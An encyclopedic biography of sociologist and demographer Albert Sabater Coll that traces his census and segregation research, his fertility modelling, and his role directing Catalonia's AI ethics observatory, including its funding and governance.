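# Albert Sabater Coll: from demography and census research to directing Catalonia's AI ethics observatory

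## Education and academic posts before the observatory

Albert Sabater Coll is a population researcher and professor of sociology at the University of Girona, where he directs the Observatory of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia (OEIAC, from its Catalan name). The university set up the observatory in 2020, by agreement with the Catalan government, as a chair, which at Girona means a sponsored unit for study and outreach, not a professorship. The OEIAC says its main aim is to study the ethical, social and legal consequences of artificial intelligence, along with the technology's risks and opportunities. The rector has also appointed Sabater the university's delegate for responsible AI (*Resolució del rector, per la qual nomena Albert Sabater Coll delegat*).

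Sabater came to AI from demography, the statistical study of how births, deaths and moves change the size and make-up of a population. Demographers rely on a few kinds of source. A census counts everyone in a country at one date, usually every ten years, with a short set of questions for each household. A population register is a running list of residents that officials update as births, deaths and changes of address occur. In a sample survey, researchers put longer questions to a few thousand people, whom statisticians pick to represent the rest of the population. Sabater trained in Spain, where each municipality keeps a register called the *padrón*, and in Britain, which has no register and where researchers rely more on the census.

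### From geography to census research

Sabater gave the fullest account of that training in an author profile for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Sabater wrote it while working at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, so it does not cover the later period in Girona. The profile is the only source for most of the dates that follow. Later biographies confirm the master's degree in demography and the Manchester doctorate but omit the years.

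Sabater received his first degree, a BA in Geography, from the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 2001. By then he was already working as a junior research assistant at the Centre for Demographic Studies (CED), a research institute on the university's campus. In 2002 he received an MA in Demography, *cum laude*, jointly from the Department of Geography and the CED. This was a smaller change of subject than the names suggest, because a good deal of demography in Barcelona was, and still is, done in the geography department. In a bulletin, the CED (2023) congratulated one of its researchers on winning a post in that department, with a profile in demographic and social dynamics.

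None of Sabater's degrees is in sociology, the field of his later post at Girona. A July 2022 biography in Barcelona Metròpolis, the city's magazine, introduces him only as a "sociologist", which describes the job he held rather than his education.

Sabater went to England on a Marie Curie fellowship, which the European Union funds so that researchers can train or work in a country other than their own. He used it to take an MSc in Social Research Methods and Statistics in 2003 at the University of Manchester, in what is now the Cathie Marsh Institute for Social Research, the university's centre for quantitative social science. Pau Miret, a sociologist at the CED, also went from Barcelona to the institute under the Marie Curie programme, according to IDEES's *Pau Miret*. Sabater writes that the fellowship allowed him to pursue the MSc and led on to the PhD, but it is unclear from that wording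 whether it also paid for the doctoral years.

Sabater received a doctorate from Manchester in 2008, and biographies give it three different names. Sabater calls it a PhD in Census and Survey Research. *Albert Sabater Coll*, a biography that Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB) last updated in October 2023, calls it a PhD in Social Statistics. Pompeu Fabra University's *Albert Sabater* gives "Social Statistics, Censuses and Surveys", which looks like a combination of the other two. All three place the degree at Manchester, and nothing suggests a second doctorate. The original name probably came from Sabater's unit, which in 2008 was still the Centre for Census and Survey Research, and "social statistics" was probably used later because it describes the same training in terms that a non-specialist Catalan audience could follow. Sabater's own version is preferable because it is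 the closest in time to the degree.

The biographies agree that the thesis dealt with bias in population data. *Enhancing the population census*, a paper by Sabater and Simpson from the same period, illustrates the problem. Comparisons of ethnic groups between censuses can be badly wrong unless researchers first correct for the people each census missed and for changes in its categories.

### Fellowships in Manchester, Barcelona and St Andrews

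For roughly the next ten years Sabater held fixed-term or externally funded research posts, as is common in British and Spanish universities for people with a doctorate but no permanent position. The profile in The Conversation lists the posts without dates, apparently in chronological order.

The first post was at Manchester, in the Understanding Population Trends and Processes programme. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science, paid for the programme. Sabater studied where ethnic groups live at different ages. The post cannot have lasted long after the doctorate, since Sabater was back at the CED in Barcelona by November 2008. It either ran for some months of that year or overlapped with the end of the thesis.

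Sabater's post at the CED was a Juan de la Cierva fellowship, a competitive grant from the Spanish state that pays the salary of a researcher in the first years after the PhD. It ranks below the Ramón y Cajal grant, which goes to researchers with a longer record. In the same 2023 bulletin, the CED praises the Ramón y Cajal winners for exceptional work already done and the Juan de la Cierva winner for great potential and a promising career. With the fellowship, Sabater returned to the institute that had first employed him as a student. He was there in November 2008, but that date doesn't establish when the grant began or ended.

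Sabater moved from Barcelona to St Andrews, first to the Centre for Housing Research, a university unit that studies housing and neighbourhoods, and then to a research fellowship in the Centre for Population Change. The latter is a larger centre, funded by the ESRC and led by the University of Southampton, with members at several other universities. Centre for Population Change's *Our people* lists specialists in demographic forecasting, mortality and old age among the Southampton staff, but Sabater worked in a different area. Centre for Population Change's *Fertility in the context of economic recession and international migration*, the outline of a project comparing Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, lists him as a contributor. In the profile he gives his interests at the time as fertility and family change, inequalities in health, and the geography of ageing and migration.

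Sabater's move to Scotland is hard to date. A conference abstract by Graham, Sabater and Fiori (2016), *Fertility change in the context of economic recession in Italy and Spain*, lists him at St Andrews, as does *Albert Sabater*, a Demographic Research author page accompanying an article of March 2017. He was in Barcelona in late 2008, more than seven years before that abstract, and the public biographies give the order of his posts in between but not their dates. The rest of the Juan de la Cierva fellowship and all of the housing post must fall within that period.

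Sabater also mentions two visiting fellowships, again without dates. A visiting fellow keeps a post at home while having access to another institution's library, seminars and researchers for a few weeks or months, so these fellowships suggest standing and contacts more than employment. One was at Princeton University's Office of Population Research, which APC (2025), the association of American population centres, includes in its guide to such institutes. The other was at the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing. According to its own description on Hospitality Net, *Oxford Institute of Population Ageing*, the institute dates from 1998, when a grant from the American National Institute on Aging funded a British centre on the demography and economics of ageing, modelled on US population centres.

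### The professorship at Girona

At Girona, Sabater joined the Faculty of Economic and Business Sciences as a Serra Húnter professor of sociology. It is the first post in the record with sociology in its title. His papers from his years at St Andrews listed his affiliation as the School of Geography and Sustainable Development. According to Pompeu Fabra University, he also coordinates the Girona faculty's master's degree in business economics.

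Biographies differ over the exact field of Sabater's post. Barcelona Metròpolis and Pompeu Fabra University give it as "Sociology". The CCCB and *Albert Sabater*, a speaker's biography from MWC Barcelona, the mobile-phone industry's annual congress, give "Computational Sociology", the study of society with programming and large data sets. This is probably a specialism within the same post, since the two biographies that name a faculty, Barcelona Metròpolis and the CCCB, name the same one. The congress biography credits Sabater with more than twenty years of computational social research methods and ethics, which is possible only if the total includes the census research. The CCCB also calls Sabater the observatory's "Chair", confusing the unit with the person who runs it; the OEIAC's own staff page lists Sabater as director.

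The Serra Húnter programme, named after the philosopher Jaume Serra Húnter, is a Catalan government scheme to recruit academics through open international competition, in a university system that had long hired from within. Josep Domingo, the programme's academic director, described how it works in *Assessment and accreditation of tenure-eligible lecturers under the Serra Húnter Programme* (2020), an article for the Catalan agency that checks university quality. The government pays half the cost of each post and in return gets a say in who fills it. The university must define the post broadly and advertise it abroad. A panel of five then chooses the candidate. Only the panel's secretary may come from the hiring university, and two or three of the other members must work outside Spain. One panel at Girona, for a post in public opinion, had a chair from Madrid, a secretary from Girona and members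 from Amsterdam, Bath and Barcelona.

Domingo estimated that there were around twenty applicants for each contract, and the Government of Catalonia (2023) counted 889 applications for the 52 posts in that year's first call. The government asks for a doctorate and an excellent record, preferably with international experience, so Sabater's years in Britain suited the programme.

The title "Serra Húnter professor" leaves the grade open, because the programme recruits at two levels. The lower is the *lector*, or tenure-eligible lecturer, who has a contract of up to five years. The upper is the *agregat*, a permanent post. The English names come from the University of Girona's *Places de professorat Agregat (Associate Professor) i professorat Lector (Tenure-Elegible Lecturer)*, a list of posts and panels for a call numbered 11/2022, and there *agregat* is "associate professor". (Catalan universities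 also employ a *professor associat*, who teaches part-time alongside a main job elsewhere. The Serra Húnter programme does not fund that post, so the resemblance is a trap for translators and nothing more.)

According to Domingo, a *lector* who wants to stay must pass two assessments. The university reviews the candidate's research, teaching and integration into the department. The programme runs its own review, which requires either a research accreditation with a score of at least 60 out of 100 or a favourable report that is equally hard to obtain. The members of an international panel must also confirm that their own universities would consider the candidate fit for a permanent job. A *lector* who passes both assessments must still win a competition for the senior post. If the *lector* succeeds, the government continues to pay half the cost indefinitely, which gives the department a reason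 to help its lecturers succeed.

Only one of the biographies gives Sabater's grade. Population Europe's *Albert Sabater Coll*, a page from a network of European demographic institutes, lists him as Associate Professor in Sociology, which would make the post permanent. The page is undated, and it is unclear from it whether he started at that grade or rose to it. He probably started at the lower grade, as a *lector*. Domingo writes that the universities and the programme gave priority to that grade from 2015, and in the two calls that the Government of Catalonia describes for 2023, 96 of the 100 posts were for tenure-eligible lecturers. But some posts did allow direct entry at the upper grade, including at Girona, where the university's *Terms and conditions* for the 11/2022 call offer permanent contracts for associate professors as well as temporary contracts. Sabater was ten years past his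 doctorate by 2018, so he would easily have met the requirement of three years' postdoctoral experience that the government set for associate professors in 2023.

The year of the appointment is missing from all the biographies, so it has to be inferred from the affiliations Sabater used in print. *Unpacking Summary Measures of Ethnic Residential Segregation* (Sabater and Catney, 2018), published in March 2018, lists him at St Andrews. The St Andrews research portal also includes *The significance of age to the study of ethnic residential segregation* (Sabater and Catney, 2018), a shorter piece for a demographers' newsletter from the end of that October. *International Migration and Fertility Variation in Spain during the Economic Recession* (Sabater and Graham, 2019), in a 2019 journal issue, still lists him at St Andrews. The earliest dated biography that places him at Girona appeared in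 Barcelona Metròpolis in July 2022.

The 2019 paper is poor evidence that Sabater was still in Scotland that year, because an article can take a year or more to reach a printed issue and authors often keep the address they had when they submitted it. The July 2022 date is reliable, but only as the latest possible date for his move. Sabater therefore moved between about 2018 and the middle of 2022, probably in the first half of that period if he directed the observatory from its creation in 2020.

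## Research on census, migration and fertility data

Much of Sabater's statistical research uses a set of population figures that he built with Ludi Simpson at Manchester. They wanted to trace how the ethnic make-up of small areas in England and Wales had changed between the 1991 and 2001 censuses, but comparing the published counts gave distorted results. Sabater and Simpson found that the distortion gets worse as the areas get smaller, which makes it a serious problem for wards, the electoral districts of five or six thousand people that much of this work uses to represent neighbourhoods.

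### Making two censuses comparable

Part of the trouble was that the 2001 results had several "Mixed" ethnic groups with no equivalent in 1991. *Demographic Explanations for Changes in Ethnic Residential Segregation across the Life Course* (Sabater and Finney, 2010) uses estimates with eight ethnic categories: White, Caribbean, African, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese and Other. Including the Mixed groups in Other keeps the totals complete, but it means that Other covers a different set of people in each year. The published age bands had also changed. Sabater and Simpson estimated the population at each year of age so that users could build the age bands they needed.

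A harder problem was non-response, the people whom a census misses. The 1991 counts were lower than expected even after officials had added estimated residents for homes without a completed form, according to Norman, Simpson and Sabater (2008), in *‘Estimating with Confidence’ and hindsight*. The shortfall varied by area, age and ethnic group, and the 2001 census missed fewer people. If a district had 1,000 members of a group in both years, but the 1991 count included 900 of them and the 2001 count all 1,000, the group would seem to have grown by 11%. The remedy was to allocate official estimates of the missed population to small areas. Researchers first did this in the 1990s, in the Estimating with Confidence project, and Norman and colleagues later produced new estimates for 1991.

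Officials also counted students at their home address in 1991 but at their term-time address in 2001, so a university town could appear to gain thousands of young adults who had been there all along. Sabater and Simpson reassigned the 1991 students to their term-time addresses. Because the censuses fell on different dates, the estimates for both years refer to the middle of the year.

Finally, reviews of local government between the censuses had changed ward boundaries, cutting the number of wards from 9,509 to 8,850 and raising their average population from 5,247 to 5,880. The corrected figures use the 2001 boundaries for both years. Simpson and Sabater (2009) released these figures to other researchers in *Population Estimates by Single Year of Age, Sex and Ethnic Group*. They covered every district, ward and Output Area, the smallest unit in the census results, and kept the figures consistent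 with the latest official population totals.

Compared with these complete population estimates, the raw census counts exaggerate the growth of non-White populations in the 1990s because the 1991 census missed more people. The exaggeration is mainly in the cities, where the undercount was worst, so the raw counts also understate how far ethnic diversity was spreading beyond them. By either measure, non-White numbers rose in every district except Suffolk Coastal, Cherwell and Forest Heath, where American forces had withdrawn.

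The corrected figures are still estimates. The method adds people whom nobody observed and assigns them an ethnic group and address based on assumptions about who is missed and where.

### The index of dissimilarity

To measure how separately two groups live, Sabater mostly used the index of dissimilarity, D:

D = 100 × ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

In this formula, aᵢ is the number of people from one group in area i and A is that group's total across all areas, while bᵢ and B are the same figures for the comparison group. The formula takes the difference between the two groups' shares in each area, ignoring its sign, then halves the sum of these differences and multiplies it by 100. The result ranges from 0 (both groups have the same spread) to 100 (they share no area). By a common rule of thumb, values under 30 are low and values over 60 are high.

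An invented town has three wards, with 50, 30 and 20 minority residents and 200, 300 and 500 other residents. The wards hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the minority and 20%, 30% and 50% of everyone else. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and D is half their sum, or 30. This means 30% of the minority would have to move from the first ward to the third for the two groups to be spread in the same way.

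Now suppose officials merge the first and third wards. The new ward holds 70 members of the minority and 700 others, which is 70% of each group, and the second ward holds the remaining 30% of each. D falls to 0 although nobody has moved. Merging areas can lower D or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A cut in the number of wards, like the one between 1991 and 2001, will therefore tend to look like integration.

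Sabater also used the index of isolation, or P*, which measures a group's share of the population in the area where its average member lives. It can move in the opposite direction to D. Between 1991 and 2001 the Pakistani group became more evenly spread, but its P* rose from 14.0 to 16.8 because the group had grown. Even in 2001, its average member lived in a ward where more than 80% of residents belonged to other groups.

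### Ethnic segregation in the 1990s

In November 2008 Sabater published results for seven ethnic groups across the wards of England and Wales. He calculated D between each group and everyone else, once from the census counts and once from the complete estimates. The 1991 census figures in his table use 2001 boundaries.

| Group | Census 1991 | Census 2001 | Complete estimates 1991 | Complete estimates 2001 |
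|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Black Caribbean | 68.6 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Black African | 70.7 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Indian | 64.8 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 60.9 |
| Pakistani | 74.5 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 69.7 |
| Bangladeshi | 73.1 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | 41.0 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 37.5 |

For most groups, the corrections make the fall in D larger. The Pakistani figure drops by 2.7 points on census counts and by 4.5 on complete estimates. The Black African figure hardly changes on either. The Chinese group is the only one for which the choice of data reverses the result. Its D rises from 41.0 to 42.0 on census counts but falls from 42.5 to 37.5 on complete estimates. If Sabater had left the 1991 wards unadjusted, the group's D on census counts would have barely changed, from 42.2 to 42.0.

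Sabater argues that the falls are steeper because the corrections add missed people to the minority groups and to the rest of the population in the same geographical pattern, which makes the two distributions more alike. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the method places missing people. Six of the seven groups also show at least a slight fall in the raw counts, so the general direction does not depend on the corrections. The Chinese result does depend entirely on them, and most of the difference they make is in 2001, when the complete estimate is 4.5 points below the census figure.

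Sabater also followed eight age cohorts, comparing, for example, people aged 7 to 16 in 1991 with those aged 17 to 26 in 2001. These are the same generation but not exactly the same people, because some had died or left and others had arrived. This cohort had the clearest fall in segregation. Children live wherever their parents live, and many young adults move to more mixed areas for university or work. The Chinese group was again the exception. Its young adults became less evenly spread, probably because overseas students clustered around universities. Some places went against the national trend. Among young adults, D rose for Black Africans in Southwark and for the Chinese in Manchester, and in middle adulthood it rose for Pakistanis in Bradford and Bangladeshis in Birmingham.

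These figures don't show why people live where they do. A D of 70 is compatible with discrimination by landlords, a wish to live near relatives, cheap housing in one part of town, or all of these together. The index also doesn't account for where the areas lie, so a minority in five adjoining wards can have the same D as one in five scattered wards. When a group is very small, a few households can shift the figure, which is why Sabater and Finney warned against giving much weight to the changes among older members of minorities.

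The causes mattered because British politicians had become worried about segregation again after 2001, and people spoke of "White flight" and minority "self-segregation". Sabater and Finney tested these ideas against migration data. For small areas they used net migration, which researchers had calculated by taking the change in a group's population, subtracting births and adding deaths. British birth and death records do not give ethnic group, so the births and deaths for each group were estimates as well, and any error in them affects the migration figure. For individual moves they used 3% samples of anonymous records from the 2001 census, which asked people where they had lived a year earlier.

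They found much the same pattern in every ethnic group. Young adults moved into cities, while families and older adults moved out to the suburbs. This is good evidence against the idea that White residents were leaving diverse areas in a way others were not. It is weaker evidence about why people moved, because the census did not ask them.

### Age and ethnic segregation after 2001

Ten years after the first results, Sabater and Catney extended the work to 2011, covering 8,546 wards and eight groups, now including White British and Other White. They argued that a single figure for a whole ethnic group hides large differences by age. In 2011, segregation was highest among people aged 60 to 64, with a D of 79.8 for Bangladeshis, 75.8 for Pakistanis and 72.5 for Black Africans. It was generally lower between the ages of 20 and 44 and higher again among children and teenagers.

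The cohort results were more striking. Among Black Africans who were 10 to 14 in 2001, D had fallen by 19.9 points by the time they were 20 to 24. The fall was 12.6 points for Black Caribbeans, 10.1 for Indians, 8.5 for Bangladeshis and 7.9 for Pakistanis. Later in life, D rose instead, by 3.6 points for Pakistanis and Bangladeshis who were 35 to 39 in 2001 and by 3.1 for White British people who were 50 to 54.

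This doesn't quite fit the earlier findings. In 2008 Sabater found that segregation was highest in middle adulthood and much lower after retirement. The two studies are not directly comparable, because their age bands differ and the 2018 study stops at 64. But people in their thirties and forties in 1991 were in their fifties and sixties by 2011, so the peak may have moved to older ages as they aged. If so, it belongs to a generation that settled in particular neighbourhoods and stayed, and later generations will not necessarily repeat it. Sabater and Catney considered neighbourhood attachment, years of disadvantage in the housing market and racial discrimination as possible reasons for staying, but their data cannot separate these.

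### Where older and younger adults live

In *The spatialities of ageing*, Sabater, Graham and Finney (2017) applied the same method to age alone, comparing people aged 65 and over with people aged 25 to 40 in the censuses of 1991, 2001 and 2011. They left out the youngest adults because students would have dominated the results, and people in their fifties because many still had children at home. They treated the 181,408 Output Areas of England and Wales as neighbourhoods, each designed to have between 100 and 625 residents.

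Between 1991 and 2011, D, the index of age segregation, rose from 28.7 to 39.6. That is still moderate, and it isn't comparable with the ward figures for ethnic groups because small areas tend to produce higher values. The number of local authority districts with moderate age segregation rose from 33 of 348 in 1991 to 198 in 2011. Only Central Bedfordshire, at 64.1, counted as high. Rural districts were generally more segregated than cities, but the gap was narrowing. In Manchester, Leeds, Preston and York, the index rose from about 20 to about 35.

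During the 1990s, most ethnic groups were becoming more evenly spread, but the old and the young were living increasingly apart. Sabater and colleagues said the causes were unclear. They suggested that older people were increasingly staying put and that a housing shortage was keeping young adults in the cities. They also raised the possibility of distrust between generations and pointed to the age gap in the vote to leave the European Union, but this is conjecture, as the study has no data on votes or on contact between neighbours.

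Six years later, Sabater Coll and Finney examined the housing explanation in *Age segregation and housing unaffordability* by linking the population figures to local house prices and household incomes. They found a strong association between age segregation and unaffordable housing. This supports the explanation but does not settle which came first, since an area may become expensive because it is popular with well-off older buyers. Wilkie (2026) has since extended the analysis to Scotland in *The Changing Geographies of Ageing and Age Mixing Across Urban Rural Areas*.

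### Recession, migration and births in Spain

Sabater moved from studying where people live to studying fertility with Elspeth Graham, a geographer at St Andrews. Spain's total fertility rate fell from 1.39 in 2008 to 1.24 in 2013, then recovered to 1.29 in 2015. The rate is the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. Other researchers had mostly blamed the fall on unemployment. Sabater and Graham asked whether migration had also played a part, because Spain had gone from being Europe's main destination for migrants to having more people leaving than arriving.

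They used annual figures for 50 provinces from 2008 to 2015, or 400 observations. Neighbouring provinces resemble one another and affect one another, which breaks the usual assumption in regression that each observation is independent. Sabater and Graham therefore chose a spatial Durbin model, which brings in the neighbours:

Yₜ = τYₜ₋₁ + δWYₜ + ηWYₜ₋₁ + Xₜβ + WXₜθ + μ + λₜ

Y is fertility in each province in year t, and X holds the explanatory variables, such as unemployment or migration. W is a table of which provinces count as neighbours (the five nearest gave the best fit), so WY and WX stand for fertility and conditions in neighbouring provinces. The terms μ and λ account for factors that are constant within a province or common to all provinces in a given year. The results distinguish direct effects within a province from spillovers between provinces.

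Sabater and Graham estimated the short-term effect of unemployment on fertility at −0.107. They describe this as a 10.7% fall in fertility for a "one-unit increase", which is easy to misread as one percentage point of unemployment. They had converted all the variables to logarithms, so the estimate means that a 10% rise in the unemployment rate, say from 20% to 22%, goes with fertility about 1% lower. The estimate for female unemployment was larger, at −0.155, and about three-quarters of it was spillover.

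Emigration had an effect of −0.086, nearly all of it between provinces. Immigration by women had a positive effect of 0.084, but the estimate for all immigrants was too uncertain to count as a finding. Sabater and Graham concluded that fertility would probably have dropped further without immigration. They modelled unemployment and migration separately because each influences the other, so the effects cannot be added together. They described the relationships as predictive, not causal.

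The finding on emigration is the most original and the hardest to interpret. Sabater and Graham reason that emigrants are mostly young, so their departure shrinks the age groups that have children. That would reduce births. But the total fertility rate already adjusts for the number of women at each age, so it should fall only if the women who leave would have had more children than those who stay, or if emigration changes the behaviour of those who stay. The effect for female emigration alone was also weak, at −0.034. Emigrant counts are probably too low, because some people leave Spain without deregistering.

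Figures for provinces cannot show who decided against having a child. If unemployment rises and births fall in the same province, the people postponing children may be the unemployed or employed couples who fear losing their jobs. To allow for this, researchers on the wider project on Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom at the Centre for Population Change posed separate questions about areas and individuals, and interviewed young adults about how they experienced the recession. Some of Sabater's own work from these years also deals with individuals and families. With Graham and Spanish colleagues, he examined whether mothers in Andalusia were more likely to have a second child if they lived near relatives. In another study, he examined whether parents with little schooling live longer if their adult children are highly educated.

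Studies of that kind need records that link a person's circumstances to what happens to them later, which the tables for wards and provinces do not contain. Surveys can provide that link, but they have too few respondents to map neighbourhoods. The Annual Population Survey, run by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), has about 285,000 respondents. Even if they all lived in England and Wales, there would be only about 33 for each ward that Sabater and Catney studied, and a minority making up 3% of the population would average one respondent per ward.

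## How the observatory was founded and who directs it

The observatory that Sabater directs grew out of two plans that came together in the first half of 2020. One was Catalonia.AI, the Catalan government's artificial intelligence strategy, which had a strand on "ethics and society" and provided for an ethics observatory. The other was UdG2030, the University of Girona's strategic plan, whose motto is "the sum of intelligences".

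### From two plans to one chair

The Universitat de Girona's Governing Council approved the new unit in its *Acord per a la creació de la Càtedra d'Ètica en Intel·ligència Artificial*. According to that document, the university was already planning its own AI ethics observatory and the government wanted one for Catalonia, so the two signed a protocol under which the university's planned observatory would become Catalonia's. The OEIAC also writes that the strategy "coincides" with the university's plan.

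This was probably less a coincidence than a bid by the university. According to Universitat de Girona's *UdG2030* (2025), a progress report on the plan, one aim was to bring to Girona the observatory that the government's strategy had announced. The report also lists the government's digital policy department among the allies the university sought for its plan. However, the report dates from five years after the event, and its wording may have changed since. The university had good reason to want the observatory, because its chairs exist partly to tie it to the surrounding area, and this one would cover all of Catalonia.

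The OEIAC gives 29 June 2020 as the date of its creation. The council's published decision is undated, but it would lapse unless the council approved a collaboration agreement within three months. The 2025 progress report instead places the deal with the government in the second quarter of 2020 and the observatory's creation in the third. Most likely, the council voted on 29 June and the later date refers to the funding agreement. If so, the agreement was signed about two weeks before the deadline. The i2CAT foundation, which was to pay most of the start-up costs, signed on 14 September, and the rector, Joaquim Salvi, signed electronically two days later.

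### The agreement with i2CAT

i2CAT is a non-profit foundation in Barcelona for research and innovation in internet technology. It is private in legal form, but the Catalan government authorised its creation in 2003. The text of its agreement with the university, from Universitat de Girona (2020), is the nearest thing the observatory has to a founding charter.

The agreement gives the observatory the general purpose of studying the consequences of AI and lists nine specific aims. Some are research tasks, such as devising measures of how AI is developing in Catalonia and working out which laws will need to change. Others are practical, such as writing guides to good practice and persuading organisations to commit to them. The observatory must also work with other Catalan institutions involved in AI and with expert groups abroad. Another aim is to make it easier for companies and public bodies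 to adopt AI by promoting transparency and proper use of data.

The agreement provides for a director, who runs the observatory, and a monitoring commission. The commission has four members: the director, a second university representative chosen by the rector, a representative of the government's digital policy department and one from i2CAT. It draws up the launch plan, proposes each year's activities and assesses the annual report. Both the commission and an advisory board of at least ten recognised experts must meet at least once a year. Anyone who helps with the observatory's activities, or has done so in the past, counts as a "collaborator".

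i2CAT promised €45,000 towards the observatory's first budget, with €20,000 due on signature and €25,000 on 1 December 2020. The university put in €2,000 for 2020 and €4,000 for each year after that, and covered indirect costs such as office space. Excluding indirect costs, i2CAT provided about 96% of the money for 2020 and, if it paid nothing more, 82% of the total up to the end of 2022, when the agreement was due to expire. i2CAT could also commission specific pieces of work in 2021 and 2022. All three institutions agreed to seek outside funding.

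### The appointment of the director

Under the agreement, the rector of the University of Girona appoints the director from the university's permanent full-time teaching staff. Neither the government nor i2CAT has a formal say in the choice.

Neither the council's decision nor the agreement mentions Sabater. The earliest known notice that calls him director is OEIAC's *A Tale at the Crossroads of Artificial Intelligence, Social Assessment and Demography* (2020), which announces a seminar on 26 November 2020. He gave it at the Centre for Demographic Studies in Barcelona, where he had started as a research assistant, and part of it covered how AI systems that assess people for public benefits use demographic data.

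No public record of Sabater's appointment as director has been found, although the university's official bulletin normally publishes a short resolution when the rector names the director of a chair. The issue of 4 July 2024, for example, contains one resolution removing the director of the geography chair and another appointing a successor (Universitat de Girona, 2024). Sabater probably took up the post between the end of June and late November 2020, but a closer date would be guesswork. No known document explains why the rector chose him or whether anyone else was considered.

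Sabater seems more likely to have joined the university as an *agregat* than as a *lector*, although the Serra Húnter programme's preference for the lower grade, *lector*, would otherwise make that the likelier starting point. If the rector followed the rule on permanent staff, Sabater held a permanent post by November 2020, only about two years after he was still giving St Andrews as his address. That left little time for promotion from *lector*. The rector may have made an exception, and only the contract or the resolution could settle the matter. Either way, Sabater must have moved to Girona by late 2020.

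### Money, government and independence

The Catalan government provides most of the observatory's funding and both promotes and uses AI, so the observatory may have to criticise its main funder. i2CAT signed the agreement, but according to the university's 2025 progress report, the funding comes from the government's digital policy department "through" i2CAT.

Government money remained important after the first agreement. In mid-2025 the government paid for the launch of health and education versions of the PIO model, the observatory's self-assessment tool for organisations that use AI. The observatory pays for its yearly seminar series itself, and European recovery funds support RETECH, a 2023–2026 project with other Catalan AI bodies and the governments of Valencia and the Balearic Islands. The progress report gives no amounts, so the government's current share of the budget is unclear.

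The government has gained a seat on the monitoring commission since 2020, when it had one of four, or two if i2CAT counts as an ally. The current list, in OEIAC's *Functioning*, has three names: the coordinator of the government's AI strategy, its secretary for digital policies, and Albert Navarro, the university's vice-rector for economics and digital transformation. i2CAT is no longer on the commission, though one of its people sits on the advisory board. If the director still belongs to the commission, as the 2020 agreement requires, the government and the university have two votes each; otherwise the government has a majority. The official in charge of the AI strategy also helps plan the work of the body that is supposed to examine its ethics.

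This gives the government influence over what the observatory studies. A funder who never interferes with a report can still steer a small unit towards training courses and checklists and away from, say, auditing an algorithm in a government department. The observatory's description of its work partly fits that concern. OEIAC's annual report, *Memòria d'activitats* (2023), groups all its activities under five lines of work within Catalonia.AI: research on ethical and social impacts, guidelines, knowledge transfer, relations with international bodies, and collaboration with experts. Inspecting the government's own systems is not among them. According to the same report, the observatory also has a representative on the government's data ethics committee, so it advises the government from inside too.

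The arrangement also includes real protections. The rector appoints the director, and a director with a permanent university post keeps their salary if the government withdraws its support. That is probably the best argument for the rule on permanent staff, whatever the reason for it was in 2020. The commission proposes the programme and assesses the annual report, but the agreement gives it no right to approve or block publications. However, no clause expressly guarantees the freedom to publish, and the rector, who can remove the director of a chair, also signs the university's agreements with the government.

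None of this is evidence that anyone has interfered with the observatory's findings. The arrangement is common for sponsored university units, many of which do honest work. But the observatory is not an independent regulator or watchdog, which matters particularly when it writes about AI in the Catalan administration. Sabater has been open about the connection, describing the observatory as a pillar of Catalonia's AI strategy in a lecture in Andorra, *Ètica i transparència en l'ús de la IA a les universitats* (Sabater Coll, 2026).

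The advisory board could balance the government's influence, at least in theory. It has twenty members, twice the minimum. Several are well-known computer scientists, including Carme Torras, Nuria Oliver, Ramon López de Mántaras and Ricardo Baeza-Yates. Others come from bioethics, social psychology, journalism, Barcelona city council's computing institute, the consultancy NTT Data and the voluntary sector. The board can spot technical mistakes or neglected social harms that a director trained in population statistics might miss, and some members have enough standing to object in public.

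However, the board's formal role is weak. The monitoring commission proposes the board, and the agreement gives it no vote on the programme or the money. Some members also belong to organisations with a stake in the strategy, such as i2CAT and CIDAI, a centre for data and AI innovation that is another of the strategy's pillars. No minutes are published, so it is impossible to tell how often the board has changed the observatory's plans. The list of more than thirty collaborators, among them the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and Carissa Véliz, shows the observatory's contacts but is little evidence of supervision, since a person can qualify by having once taken part in an event.

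### Offices held in 2026

Sabater was still director in 2026. He signed the published version of the Andorra lecture as director, and there is no sign of a successor as of December 2026. He also gave his department there as Business, in the Faculty of Economic and Business Sciences, which is consistent with his professorship in sociology because Girona's sociology section is part of that department.

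His most recent known post is rector's delegate for responsible AI. The University of Girona lists the appointment as resolution eBOU-4047 without a date, but the bulletin's numbering allows a rough estimate. The July 2024 issue reached number 3487, and the 6 February 2025 issue (Universitat de Girona, 2025) was at about 3700, so the appointment came after that February. At the same pace of roughly one entry a day, number 4047 would fall around the end of 2025, give or take a few months because the university publishes at an uneven rate.

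As delegate, Sabater belongs to the university's working group on the EU AI Act, the European law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Universitat de Girona's *Working group for the implementation of the RIA* (RIA is the Catalan abbreviation for the Act) lists nine members, including two vice-rectors, the data protection officer, the head of information security and the director of the library. One of the vice-rectors, Navarro, also represents the university on the observatory's monitoring commission. The group organises seminars and training, publishes guidance on AI in teaching, research and management, and is to draw up a catalogue of the AI tools in use at the university. The resolution cited on the page, eBOU-4299, amended a group that already existed.

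No public document sets out the delegate's duties, but the Andorra lecture gives some idea of the policy Sabater favours. He argued that a university cannot give students a chatbot and let them use it as they like. He said that teachers preparing material and students being assessed should have different rules, and that students should record how they used a tool, including their instructions to it and where it failed, much as they already cite their reading. If every student handed in work written by a language model, he said, the university could not fail them all and would have to find new methods of assessment.

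An undated biography from Pompeu Fabra University lists Sabater as coordinator of the master's degree in business economics, but no source from 2026 confirms that he still holds the position.

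## Research and assessment tools on AI

In his November 2020 seminar at the Centre for Demographic Studies, Sabater argued that governments make value judgements when they use algorithms to decide who receives public benefits. According to OEIAC's summary of the seminar, officials in more and more countries use AI to assess people's sociodemographic profiles before awarding child allowances, unemployment benefits, health insurance or pensions. The software in effect sorts applicants into categories such as deserving and undeserving, and a refusal can have serious consequences for a whole family.

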